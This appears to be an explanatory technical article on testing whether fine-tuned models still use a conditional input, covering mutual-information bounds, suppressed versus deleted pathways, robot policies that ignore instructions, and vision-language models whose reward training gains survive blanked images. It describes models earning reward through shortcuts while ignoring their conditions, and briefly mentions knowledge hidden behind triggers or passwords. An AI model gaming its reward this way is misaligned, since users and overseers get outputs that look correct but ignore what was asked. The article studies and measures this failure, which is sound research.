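# Detecting whether a fine-tuned model still uses a conditional input

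## What does it mean for a model to use, suppress or lose a conditional input?

Many machine-learning models receive material to work on and a *condition*, written c, that should change how they work on it. The rest of the input is x. In a translation system, x is the text and c is the target language, and in a chatbot, x is the question and c is a note about who is asking. The model assigns each possible output y a probability given x and c, written p(y | x, c). If the condition works as intended, changing c while x stays fixed shifts these probabilities in the right direction.

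Developers usually keep training a model after it first works, and the extra training can produce a model that scores well even though c barely affects its output y. The *conditional pathway* is the chain of internal computation through which c changes y. When y no longer follows c, the pathway may be gone, it may be intact but unused, or a stronger influence may be overriding it.

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, take at least a written task instruction and a visual observation and produce movements, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). The instruction is the conditional input c. With the same objects on the same table, a request for the butter should send the robot's arm to a different place than a request for the soup.

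In visual question answering, the image can serve as c. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, point to questions such as "What action is the bipolar performing?", where the instrument's name already narrows the answer. When they withheld the image, accuracy on questions about actions and their targets fell very little. Other question sets do require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy without the image fell to the level that text alone supports. Training a small model against a reward made it better at answering from the image, so reward training does not always weaken a model's use of c.

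The condition can also be a short tag that names the audience. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) compares medical explanations by school grade level, a measure of reading difficulty. A system named XstrAI wrote at grade 17.1 for clinicians and 12.1 for patients. Another, B2-gemma, also responded to the audience, but much less, writing at grade 11.4 for clinicians and 10.4 for patients.

### The parts of a model that matter here

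A neural network computes its output in a series of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it using adjustable *weights*, and outputs a new list. The lists passed between layers are called *hidden activations*. A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on tokens, which are short pieces of text or patches of an image, and every token has its own activations at every layer. *Attention* moves information between tokens by computing how much weight each token gives the others and mixing their activations in that proportion. A tag at the top of a prompt can affect the two-hundredth word of the answer only if attention carries information from the tag to that point, directly or through tokens in between. The last layer turns activations into a score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

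*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model, and the *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under examination. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply a target answer for each prompt, and training raises its probability. In reward training, the model produces answers, a scoring function rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the usual objective as expected reward minus a penalty, where the penalty is 1/β times a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from the base model's. A larger β weakens this penalty. No term in the objective specifically rewards using the condition c, so training can teach the model a *shortcut*, a way of earning the reward that does not need the condition, if one exists.

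### An invented medical assistant

Suppose an assistant answers health questions, and every prompt carries the tag "clinician" or "patient". It should write technically for clinicians and plainly for patients. To keep the arithmetic small, let y have just two values, technical and plain. These are invented numbers, chosen for illustration:

| Probability of a technical answer | c = clinician | c = patient |
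|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After reward training | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The tag used to shift the probability by 80 percentage points and now shifts it by 4. The values in the patient column have hardly changed, so a reviewer who reads only answers to patients would find nothing wrong.

Information theory gives a way to put the loss in one number. The *entropy* of an output is the average surprise in it, measured in bits:

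H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an output that never varies has an entropy of 0. *Conditional mutual information*, or CMI, is the amount by which learning c reduces the entropy of y for someone who already has x:

I(y; c | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c)

CMI equals zero exactly when the model's output probabilities are the same under every condition in the test. Its value depends on how often each condition occurs, which the tester has to choose. CMI also doesn't measure the direction of the effect. An assistant that reversed the base model's probabilities, writing technically for patients and plainly for clinicians, would have the same CMI as the base model.

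### Used, overridden, suppressed, deleted, never learned

A pathway counts as *used* when changing c moves the output as it should. The base assistant is in this state.

An *overridden* pathway still pushes the output the right way, but a stronger influence usually outweighs it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found one in π0.5, a robot-control model. When they moved the requested object away from its training position, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 trials by a strict count. Blocking the route by which the instruction guides the reading of the image lowered the count to 0, while blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action raised it to 64. The image-based route had therefore been steering the arm correctly. The case is awkward because the stronger influence also came from the instruction, which named the object and so called up its old location,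 meaning that the robot does respond to its condition, but in the wrong way.

A *suppressed* pathway has almost no effect on the output, but its parts survive and a light intervention can restore it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, created this state in a toy network that compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs the features. They trained the network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while keeping the compressing part frozen. Afterwards, the B output separated inputs with B from inputs without it at 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, B's old bias term, raised this to 0.815. When they also trained the compressing part, at the same rate, the same repair achieved only 0.501, although more flexible classifiers could still find traces of B in the hidden activations. The loss of a feature from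 the output can therefore reflect either a single changed number or serious internal damage.

Dierking and colleagues studied the closest real counterpart to the medical assistant. They fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions to favor one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and then instructed them to answer from one side or the other. The models were highly steerable at first. After enough training, when steering failed on multiple-choice questions, they chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested. The researchers then briefly trained Llama-3.1 on a related task, identifying which answer expresses a given view, and its success at following the instruction rose from near zero to over 90 percent on unseen questions. This looks like suppression, but the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some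 of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks. To judge whether the training was brief, we would also need to know how much training a model that never had the skill would need.

By the same measure, a pathway is *deleted* if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Other papers use different definitions, which matters when comparing results. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deletion" for the complete removal of the relevant representations from every layer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts knowledge as erased once no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning may still do so. Some of what Dingeto calls erased would therefore count as suppressed under the definition based on retraining.

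In the *never learned* state, the model never had a pathway for using the input. The practical difference from suppression appears when someone tries to train the ability in. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, whereas keeping the material out of the pretraining data is harder to undo.

A model may suppress a conditional input early in fine-tuning and lose it only much later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules but could still interpret them in context for orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues propose that a steady training signal stops the behaviour quickly because it pushes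 the weights the same way at every step, while the random noise in the updates largely cancels out and so degrades the representation far more slowly. Consistent with this, the time until the models stopped producing the rules scaled as 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each update), and the time until they lost the representation scaled as 1/η².

A similar gap appeared in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model largely stopped producing French in under 100 steps. French returned immediately if training on it resumed before the representations began to erode, but relearning was markedly weaker if training resumed later. The same run can therefore suppress a pathway at first and nearly delete it later. These results all come from supervised fine-tuning, and the timing may differ in reward training.

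### One pair of numbers, four explanations

As Dingeto observes, a model that hides an answer and one that never had it can produce the same wrong output. The medical assistant's figures after reward training, 0.12 and 0.08, could come from either kind of model.

Overriding could produce technical answers at a rate of 0.12 for clinicians and 0.08 for patients. This would happen if the old behaviour decided 5 percent of the answers and the model followed a fixed habit in the rest, writing technically 7.9 percent of the time whatever the tag.

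Suppression produces the same probabilities through a different mechanism. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are useful here because a network's final scores add up on that scale. In the base model, the "clinician" tag contributes +2.2 and the "patient" tag −2.2. If both contributions shrink to a tenth, around a new default of −2.2, the probabilities are again 0.12 and 0.08. If the pathway is gone, loose word association might still produce a gap of four percentage points, since "clinician" in a prompt could make medical vocabulary slightly more likely. A model that never learned to use the tag might show the same gap for the same reason. We cannot distinguish the four cases from the final model's answers to these prompts, however many we collect.

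Testing the base assistant as well makes one of the four possibilities easy to rule out. If it scored 0.90 and 0.10, it had the pathway; if it scored 0.12 and 0.08, reward training did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues show how, without such a comparison, fine-tuning can be blamed for an earlier loss. An older robot model, π0, also failed to reach moved objects after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks. They checked whether the model's attention from an object's name landed on that object in the image. It did in the vision-language model from which π0 descends, but not in the π0 base model, which had been through general robot training but had not yet seen any LIBERO data. On that evidence, LIBERO fine-tuning could not have destroyed the link, and the earlier robot training is the stage to examine.

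It can be hard to find a model that never had an ability, because leaving a class out of the last round of training does not produce a model that was never exposed to it. Jang and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on a very large collection and retrained it on a ten-class task with the bird class left out. It recognised 0 percent of the birds. They then shifted selected internal features toward, and well past, their values in a second model that could recognise birds, and the retrained model labelled between 96 and 100 percent of the birds correctly, depending on the layer. They attribute this to features inherited from pretraining. However, they multiplied the difference between the two models' feature values by ten before inserting it, so the second model may have supplied part of the answer.

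### What each level of access allows

Which states a tester can separate depends on what the developer makes available.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Text outputs only | Swap or remove c, collect many answers, and count |
| Output probabilities | Read small effects of c directly, and estimate CMI with less noise |
| Weights and activations | Train a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from activations), disable components, copy activations from one run into another |
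| Further training | Refit the last layer, or fine-tune briefly and measure what recovery costs |

A tester who sees only the model's text needs many answers to detect a small effect. With the invented figures, it takes roughly 450 answers per tag before the gap between 0.12 and 0.08 is twice its standard error. A tester who can see output probabilities can detect the gap for a one-word answer in two queries. Activations show whether the model still represents c, but not whether c has any influence. In the robot policies of *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), the requested target remained readable from the activations while the instruction contributed relatively little to the action. Deletion is defined by how much further training the model needs to use c again, which only someone with permission to train the model can measure.

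Auditors use the labels black-box, grey-box and white-box for similar distinctions, but not consistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access, together with output probabilities and some activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" class with source code and training data. Both papers say outside evaluators are often limited to black-box queries. Black-box access can still be enough to test the base model, because Charnock and colleagues count sampling from earlier training checkpoints as a black-box method. The developer only has to keep the old version running and let outsiders query it.

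## Why can a model earn high reward while ignoring its condition?

Training strengthens a model's use of a condition only as far as using it improves the score. If the rest of the input already reveals the condition, the model can score almost as well without using it. This problem is acute in robot datasets. As Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *LangForce*, a human operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means that the instruction is to open it.

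### When the input gives the condition away

Research on vision-language-action models expresses the problem as a bound, which comes from counting the same uncertainty in two ways. Given x, the joint uncertainty about y and c equals the uncertainty about either one plus whatever then remains about the other:

H(y, c | x) = H(y | x) + H(c | x, y)

H(y, c | x) = H(c | x) + H(y | x, c)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives:

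H(y | x) − H(y | x, c) = H(c | x) − H(c | x, y)

The left side is the CMI. The last term on the right cannot be negative, because the condition is one of a list of distinct instructions or tags. Dropping it gives the bound:

I(y; c | x) ≤ H(c | x)

If x reveals c every time, H(c | x) is zero and so is the CMI.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, connect this to training loss. They consider a policy (a model that chooses actions) that learns from demonstrations by minimising the average of −log p(y | x, c). The lowest loss it can reach is H(y | x, c) if it reads the condition and H(y | x) if it doesn't. Suppose H(c | x) is at most a small number ε. The two best losses then satisfy:

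L_with ≤ L_without ≤ L_with + ε

Their own robot policies train with a denoising loss, so for them the bound is only approximate.

In the invented medical assistant example, suppose clinicians and patients are equally common and word their questions so differently that the tag can be guessed correctly from the wording 99 percent of the time. H(c | x) is then 0.081 bits. If the target answers follow the base model's probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, a model that ignores the tag loses only 0.025 bits per answer, compared with 0.53 bits if the wording revealed nothing about the tag.

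A similar argument applies to reward training. Suppose one policy earns the most reward possible by using c, and a second policy guesses c from x and then acts as the first would. The two differ only when the guess is wrong, so if 99 percent of guesses are right, the second policy loses at most 1 percent of the range between the worst and best possible reward. If the first policy is close to the base model, the usual penalty for moving away from that model does little to discourage the second policy, because it can penalize the second more than the first only on the 1 percent of prompts where the guess is wrong.

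A model can therefore lose little by ignoring its condition, but it won't necessarily learn to do so. Xu and colleagues further argue that a policy that ignores the instruction is simpler, so gradient descent from a randomly initialised action module is biased toward it. They do not prove this, since they neither define simplicity nor analyse the path that gradient descent takes. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, which contains an earlier version of the derivation, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that the shortcut causes the final model to be vision-only. Lian and colleagues also claim more than the inequality supports when they say that it prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. A policy that follows every instruction and one that follows none can fit such data equally well, and the bound gives no reason to expect one over the other.

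The argument also does not cover a model that starts with a working pathway for using c. A fine-tuned chatbot has no newly initialised action module, and the small loss in reward from ignoring c does not push training to remove a pathway that already works.

The inequality holds for any model's outputs, so even a robot that follows every instruction perfectly would have a CMI near zero on scenes and instructions drawn from such a dataset. A tester therefore has to pair scenes with instructions that the scenes don't predict.

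Xu and colleagues' remedy offers some indirect support for the bias argument. They first train the action module on images and actions alone, then introduce language. On a simulated pick-and-place task with objects absent from training, this model succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the same architecture trained in one stage. The starting point matters, but the comparison can't show that simplicity is the reason.

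### Robot policies trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy can perform without instructions by hiding them throughout training and comparing the result with a normally trained policy. RoboCasa, like LIBERO, is a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and SimplerEnv is a simulation that looks quite different from the real-robot recordings used to train policies for it.

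| Test | Success without instructions (%) | Success with instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |
| SimplerEnv | near 0 | 55.2 |

The RoboCasa gap is only 3.2 points, about one and a half standard errors with 50 trials per task, so the instructions may have contributed nothing there. In LIBERO Goal, by contrast, several tasks share the same scene, so the policy needs the instruction to know whether a bowl belongs in the drawer or on the stove. Without instructions, it succeeded 9.8 percent of the time, close to what it would get by picking one of the suite's ten tasks at random.

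The other number in that row, the normally trained policy's 97.4 percent on Goal, is hard to reconcile with the claim that biased data makes policies ignore language. Lian and colleagues trained on all four LIBERO suites, and in three of them each scene corresponds to a single task. The policy still learned to use the instruction in Goal, where the scene leaves the task open.

On the training recordings, the policy without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full policy. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable and treat the instruction-free policy's near-total failure on SimplerEnv, which is out of distribution, as their key evidence for a vision shortcut. But 0.13 is more than 60 percent higher than 0.08, and the full policy succeeded in 55.2 percent of SimplerEnv trials. If normal training had produced a policy that ignored language, it should have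 failed about as badly as the instruction-free one. The pilots establish that a vision-only policy can do well on much of the training distribution, but not that normal training produces one.

LangForce itself is a training method that pays the policy for using the instruction. It adds this term to the objective:

log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x)

The term is large when the instruction is easier to guess from the image and action together than from the image alone. By Bayes' rule, it equals the log ratio of the policy's probability for the action with the instruction to its probability without it. The model estimates both probabilities using two branches that share weights, only one of which lets the action-related tokens attend to the instruction. Average success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2 to 66.5 percent, while adding the tokens alone raised it to 57.5 percent. Lian and colleagues also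 recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which addresses the cause of the problem by raising H(c | x).

### Reinforcement learning with the images blacked out

CMI also cannot exceed H(y | x). If x already predicts the right answer, a condition may be of little use even when it is impossible to predict from x. In visual question answering, the text rarely determines the answer completely, but it can narrow the answer enough for reward training to make progress without the image.

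In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with problems selected because they seemed to need their images. They trained two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a reward for correct final answers. In a control run, they replaced every training image with a black one and changed nothing else. They then evaluated both versions on real images.

Their physics benchmark presents each problem at four levels, from text alone at level 1 to a single image containing everything at level 4. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

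| Accuracy (%) | Level 1 | Level 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Trained with real images | 18.3 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained with black images | 20.9 | 13.0 | 7.9 |

The model improved more when it trained without pictures, but on two other physics benchmarks, PhyX and OlympiadBench, real images clearly helped the same model more.

Xiang and colleagues take the widening accuracy gap between levels as a sign that training did not improve the model's understanding of images. The gap widened partly because a difference in points tends to grow as accuracy rises. Level 4 accuracy was 65 percent of level 1 accuracy before training, 59 percent after training with real images and 62 percent after training with black ones. By either measure, training with real images didn't make the model better at handling information moved from text into a picture.

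The source of the gains was tested by deleting increasing amounts of the training text. On MathVerse, a visual mathematics benchmark, the best gain from blind training fell from about 26.6 points with a quarter of the text deleted to nearly zero with all of it deleted. On MMK12, a school mathematics set, it fell from about 19 points to less than one. The physics results were noisier but also ended near zero. Deleting only one type of content, such as the numbers or the formulas, usually left some of the gain. Answer options were a visible source of shortcuts in mathematics, but no single part of the text explained the physics gains.

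Two other controls test simpler explanations. Xiang and colleagues varied the share of images masked from 10 to 90 percent, and the gains stayed positive with no steady trend. If the gains came from some peculiarity of all-black images, they should have changed steadily with that share. Reward training also teaches a model to present its answer in the required format, which can raise scores by itself. But after the format reward had passed 90 percent, blind training still improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 19.1 points on MMK12 and 3.9 on MathVerse, compared with 21.2 and 9.6 for training with images. Learning the format therefore can't explain all of the gains, and most of what blind training exploits must come from the text.

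Some of the improvement in blind runs may come from legitimate practice at choosing physical laws and doing algebra, which helps whether or not the model can see the images. Many of the reported gains are also peaks over a training run, which overstate the improvement when runs are noisy. A successful blind run shows that a rising reward is poor evidence that a model is using its images, but it doesn't show that a normally trained model ignores them.

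### Instruction tuning and supplied context

A language model's memory can make a condition redundant in the same way. When a user pastes in a document and asks the model to answer from it, the document is the condition. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied how instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning on user requests, affects a model's use of documents that contradict what it learned in pretraining. Reliance on the document first rose and then declined, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. This happened in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and across several instruction datasets.

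Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to training examples whose document agrees with what the model already knows. A stripped-down model shows how the gradients could produce it. Let α be the weight on the document and 1 − α the weight on memory, with s_c and s_m as the support each gives to the correct answer. The total support is:

s = α s_c + (1 − α) s_m

If the probability of the correct answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), each training example pushes α by an amount proportional to:

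(1 − p)(s_c − s_m)

The factor 1 − p measures how much the model still has to learn from the example. Early in training, it is large for examples whose answer appears only in the document, and these push α up because memory gives the answer almost no support. Once the model has learned them, 1 − p is small and they have little effect on α. When memory supports the right answer more strongly than the document does, s_c − s_m is negative and the example pushes α down. Such examples can dominate later in training, especially if there are many. For α to fall after rising, rather than level off, something else has to change during training, such as fine-tuning making the memory signal s_m stronger.

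This mechanism explains why fine-tuning might reduce the influence of a condition the model was already using, which the robot argument does not explain.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related loss even when the document didn't conflict with the model's memory. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. In most of the eight open models they tested, the instruction-tuned version made more errors than the pretrained one. Errors fell sharply when they removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's, and some tuned models then did better than their pretrained versions. This required no retraining, so the tuned models could still retrieve the sentence, but the template had been suppressing that ability.

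They also found that the template shifted attention away from the user's text. Forcing some attention back to that text helped only a little. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, the share of keywords retrieved rose from 0.921 to 0.938, compared with 0.958 when they removed the template. Attention may therefore be only part of the cause.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned this bias from training data in which the user's text seldom matters. They scored each example by how much of a small tuned model's attention went to the user's text during the response. By their chosen threshold, only 10 percent of instructions in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, depended on that text, compared with 18 and 23 percent in two other datasets.

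Wang and colleagues propose adding a special marker to the context-dependent examples during fine-tuning. Users can then include the same marker when they want the model to rely on the text they supply. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, the retrieval score rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but the score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, fell from 6.49 to 5.74. The same model improved on both measures when trained on another dataset. They warn that the marker may also become associated with other stylistic features of the examples that carry it.

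Later work supports parts of this picture but doesn't repeat Goyal and colleagues' measurements over the course of training. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* reports that models trained on examples with supplied context attend to it more and rely less on memory, which fits the idea that the mix of examples matters. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) shows that the accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 71 to 56 percent when the document contradicted the model's knowledge. That comparison uses a single finished model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning made the problem worse.

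### Rewards that barely depend on the prompt

In reward training the score itself may be almost blind to the condition. Developers often use a *reward model*, a network that learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. The standard training loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is:

−log σ(r(x, c, y⁺) − r(x, c, y⁻))

Here r is the score and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If preferred responses tend to be more detailed or more polite, the reward model can widen the score gap using the responses alone.

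In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that existing reward models neglect the prompt for this reason and generalise poorly as a result. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on how the response relates to the prompt. A model whose reward comes mostly from the first part would give a technical answer nearly the same score whether the tag was "clinician" or "patient".

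Swapping prompts checks for this directly. *Poolwise* (2026) scores each response under its true prompt, several wrong prompts and one generic instruction, then counts how often the true prompt gives the highest score. With four wrong prompts, a reward model that ignored the prompt would score the true one highest about 20 percent of the time.

General-purpose language models acting as judges can also neglect a condition. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave judges an explicit criterion and compared their accuracy on cases where it agreed with their default preference and cases where it reversed that preference. Accuracy was lower in the second group, by 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 percent for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, both 2024 models. A judge that ignored the criterion would be right almost every time in the first group and almost never in the second, so both models were using the criterion, but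 not reliably.

What a condition-blind reward does to the conditional pathway depends on the training. When the usual penalty, weighted by 1/β, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, the optimal policy has a known form:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p_base(y | x, c) · exp(β r(x, y))

If r does not depend on c, the reward changes the log-odds of a technical answer by the same amount for both tags. The tag still contributes as much to the log-odds as before, but the reward overrides the pathway. If a reward for plain answers cut the probability of a technical answer from 0.90 to 0.12 for clinicians, the same shift would cut it from 0.10 to about 0.002 for patients. The invented assistant instead gave 0.12 and 0.08, so only a tenth of the original difference in log-odds remained. A reward that ignores the tag could still have started that decline, but the optimum of this objective would not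 have produced it.

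## What do swapping and removing the condition show?

A swap test replaces the condition with another valid one while keeping x fixed, and checks whether the output changes as it should. With the invented medical assistant, a tester sends the same question about chest pain twice, tagged "clinician" and then "patient", and expects a technical answer and then a plain one. Both tags have to make sense for the question and call for different answers. If the right answer is the same for both, a model that ignores the tag can also pass.

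Chatbots normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so two answers can differ even when the prompts are identical. The tester can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or can collect many answers under each tag and compare how often they are technical. Reusing a random seed does little for long answers, because the texts diverge once one token differs.

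The tester should also record what the output changed to, because a count of changed outputs mixes failures with successes. If the model keeps giving the answer that suited the old condition, it is probably ignoring the new one. If it gives an answer that suits neither condition, the change may have disrupted the model, or the model may lack the skill that the new condition requires.

### Scoring swaps in pairs

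Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, built swap tests in which the image is the condition and the question is x. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot of eight labelled points. In one image that point, K8, lies at (−1, −1). In the twin image it lies at (6, −1) and nothing else has moved, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Let C_a and C_b equal 1 for a correct answer to each twin and 0 for a wrong one. Over N pairs:

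PairAcc = (1/N) Σ C_a C_b

A model without access to the image receives the same input for both twins, so under greedy decoding it gives the same answer to both. That answer must be wrong for at least one twin, so every product is zero. Ordinary accuracy still gives the model half credit for a pair when its answer is correct for one twin.

With random sampling, a blind model can score above zero. If it gives the first right answer with probability p and the second with probability q, it gets both right with probability pq, which cannot exceed 1/4 because p + q cannot exceed 1. On clinician–patient pairs, the base medical assistant would score 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the reward-trained one 0.12 × 0.92 = 0.11. An assistant that ignored the tag and wrote technically 10 percent of the time would score 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so sampled pair accuracy barely distinguishes it from the reward-trained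 assistant. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because the reward-trained assistant would write plainly for everyone and score zero, although the tag still shifts its probabilities.

Ye and colleagues also include pairs in which the image changes but the right answer stays the same. These pairs detect a model that changes its answer whenever anything in the image changes.

### What removal can confuse

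Testers often remove or damage the condition instead of swapping it. This is easier because they don't have to work out a second correct answer, but the results are harder to interpret.

| Intervention | What the tester does | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Changes "clinician" to "patient" | The wording of the question may contradict the new tag |
| Random replacement | Inserts a tag drawn from another prompt | The new tag may match the old one or make no sense with the question |
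| Blanking | Leaves the tag field empty, or substitutes a gray image | The model may treat the blank as content and give a default answer |
| Masking | Hides part of the condition, or blocks attention to it | What remains visible may be enough, or may be misleading |
| Removal | Deletes the tag line or the image altogether | The prompt may have a form that the model never met in training |

A model's output can change after the condition is removed simply because the prompt now looks unfamiliar. This can happen with inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on data that contains an unwanted trait, using a prompt that asks for the trait, and then drop the prompt. They hope the model will stop showing the trait but keep everything else it learned. Sometimes the wanted traits also come to depend on the prompt, even when the prompt is irrelevant, an effect called *conditionalization*.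 For example, a model fine-tuned on playful French answers, always with the same unrelated fact before the request, may show neither the French nor the playfulness once the fact is removed. The effect varies widely in strength and does not appear in some training set-ups.

The unrelated fact has nothing to do with French, so if a tester deleted it and the answers switched to English, that wouldn't show that the model had been using the fact's meaning. The model might have been responding only to the prompt's usual shape. Substituting another unrelated fact would separate these possibilities better, because it would keep that shape. The same applies to the medical assistant if every one of its training prompts carried a tag. Deleting the tag line might change the answers a great deal even if the model had come to treat "clinician" and "patient" the same way.

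How the tester removes an image also affects the result. When Ye and colleagues replaced the plots with gray canvases, their models answered every coordinate question with 0, which is not a possible answer in those scenes. When they deleted the image instead, the models sometimes refused to answer. The score of exactly zero on gray canvases is therefore partly due to a default answer that could not be correct. One model that had trained on gray canvases defaulted to a coordinate that does occur, and scored 5 or 6 percent on some scenes without seeing the plots.

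### Correcting for guesswork

On an ordinary benchmark, a tester can compare accuracy with and without the image. The simple ratio of the two overstates how much the model can do blind, because guessing earns marks in both conditions. Ye and colleagues subtract chance accuracy first and call the result blind retention:

retention = (a_blind − a_chance) / (a_image − a_chance)

A value of 1 means that accuracy survives in full without the image, and 0 means that only guesswork is left. These are their results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any further training:

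| Benchmark | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Chance (%) | Simple ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| HallusionBench | 59.8 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 0.79 | −0.26 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar simple ratios, but their retention differs after correcting for chance. On HallusionBench, retention depends heavily on the figure used for chance. It is 0.79 if the questions are treated as open-ended and chance is set to zero. But the questions are yes-or-no, so 50 percent is more sensible, and retention then drops to −0.26.

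The formula also breaks down when a model barely beats chance with the image. InternVL3-9B beat chance by only 2.6 points on one set of multiple-choice questions, and its retention came out at −2.4, with a 95 percent interval from about −18 to 6.5.

High retention shows that the model can answer many of the questions from the text alone. It may still read the image when there is one and give the same answers.

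### Blind tests of reward-trained models

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two reward-based methods, GRPO and DAPO, and ran such tests on the resulting models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and DAPO is a later variant of it. The researchers tested each model on six benchmarks, most of them mathematical, with the real images, with plain black or white images, and with text alone.

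| Average accuracy (%) | Real images | Black or white images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.0 | not reported | not reported |
| After GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| After DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO model kept 94 percent of its accuracy without images. Guessing can't explain much of that, because even if chance accuracy were 25 percent on every benchmark, the figure corrected for chance would be 90 percent. Gao and colleagues conclude that reward training taught the models to bypass the images, and that the DAPO model treats images as a distraction.

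The evidence that real images were a distraction is weak. The average gain from dropping the images was half a point. On MathVista, the DAPO model gained 3.5 points with blank images but only 0.6 with text alone. On a vision-heavy version of MathVerse, it gained 0.3 with blank images and 3.5 with text alone. If real images were distracting the model, both kinds of removal should have helped by similar amounts.

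The claim about what training did needs a blind score for the base model, which the comparison lacks. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues covered parts of each image, and the base model's average fell from 42.9 to 27.5 percent, which suggests it was using the images. But a partly covered diagram can mislead a model in ways that a blank one can't, so this fall can't be fairly compared with the small drops after training. Ye and colleagues tested the same base model with and without images on held-out questions from ViRL39K, the collection Gao and colleagues used for training. It scored 50.9 percent with images and 25.0 without. After a short run of ordinary reward training, it scored 54.8 percent with images, still at least 20 points more than without them.

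The two groups' results also conflict on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. When Ye and colleagues replaced the diagrams with gray canvases, the score of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model they had trained with reward fell from 48.3 to 12.5 percent. The score of Gao and colleagues' GRPO model, trained from the same base, fell only from 40.2 to 37.8 percent. The groups used different training data and perhaps different scoring, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

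One of the transcripts that Gao and colleagues print raises a further doubt. The question asked how many items in a bar chart sold fewer than five units in at least one shop. Given a blank image instead of the chart, the DAPO model listed the sales of four items in two shops, and all eight figures matched those it read from the real chart. Gao and colleagues describe the figures as hallucinated, but nobody could guess all eight from the question alone. The model may have memorised the chart, or it may have received the real image after all. The other language model that Gao and colleagues used to shorten the transcripts may also have copied figures from one transcript to another.

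Twin images help check whether the removal worked. If it did, greedy pair accuracy must be zero, as it was in every image-removal condition that Ye and colleagues tested on their paired tasks.

### Needing an image and learning from images

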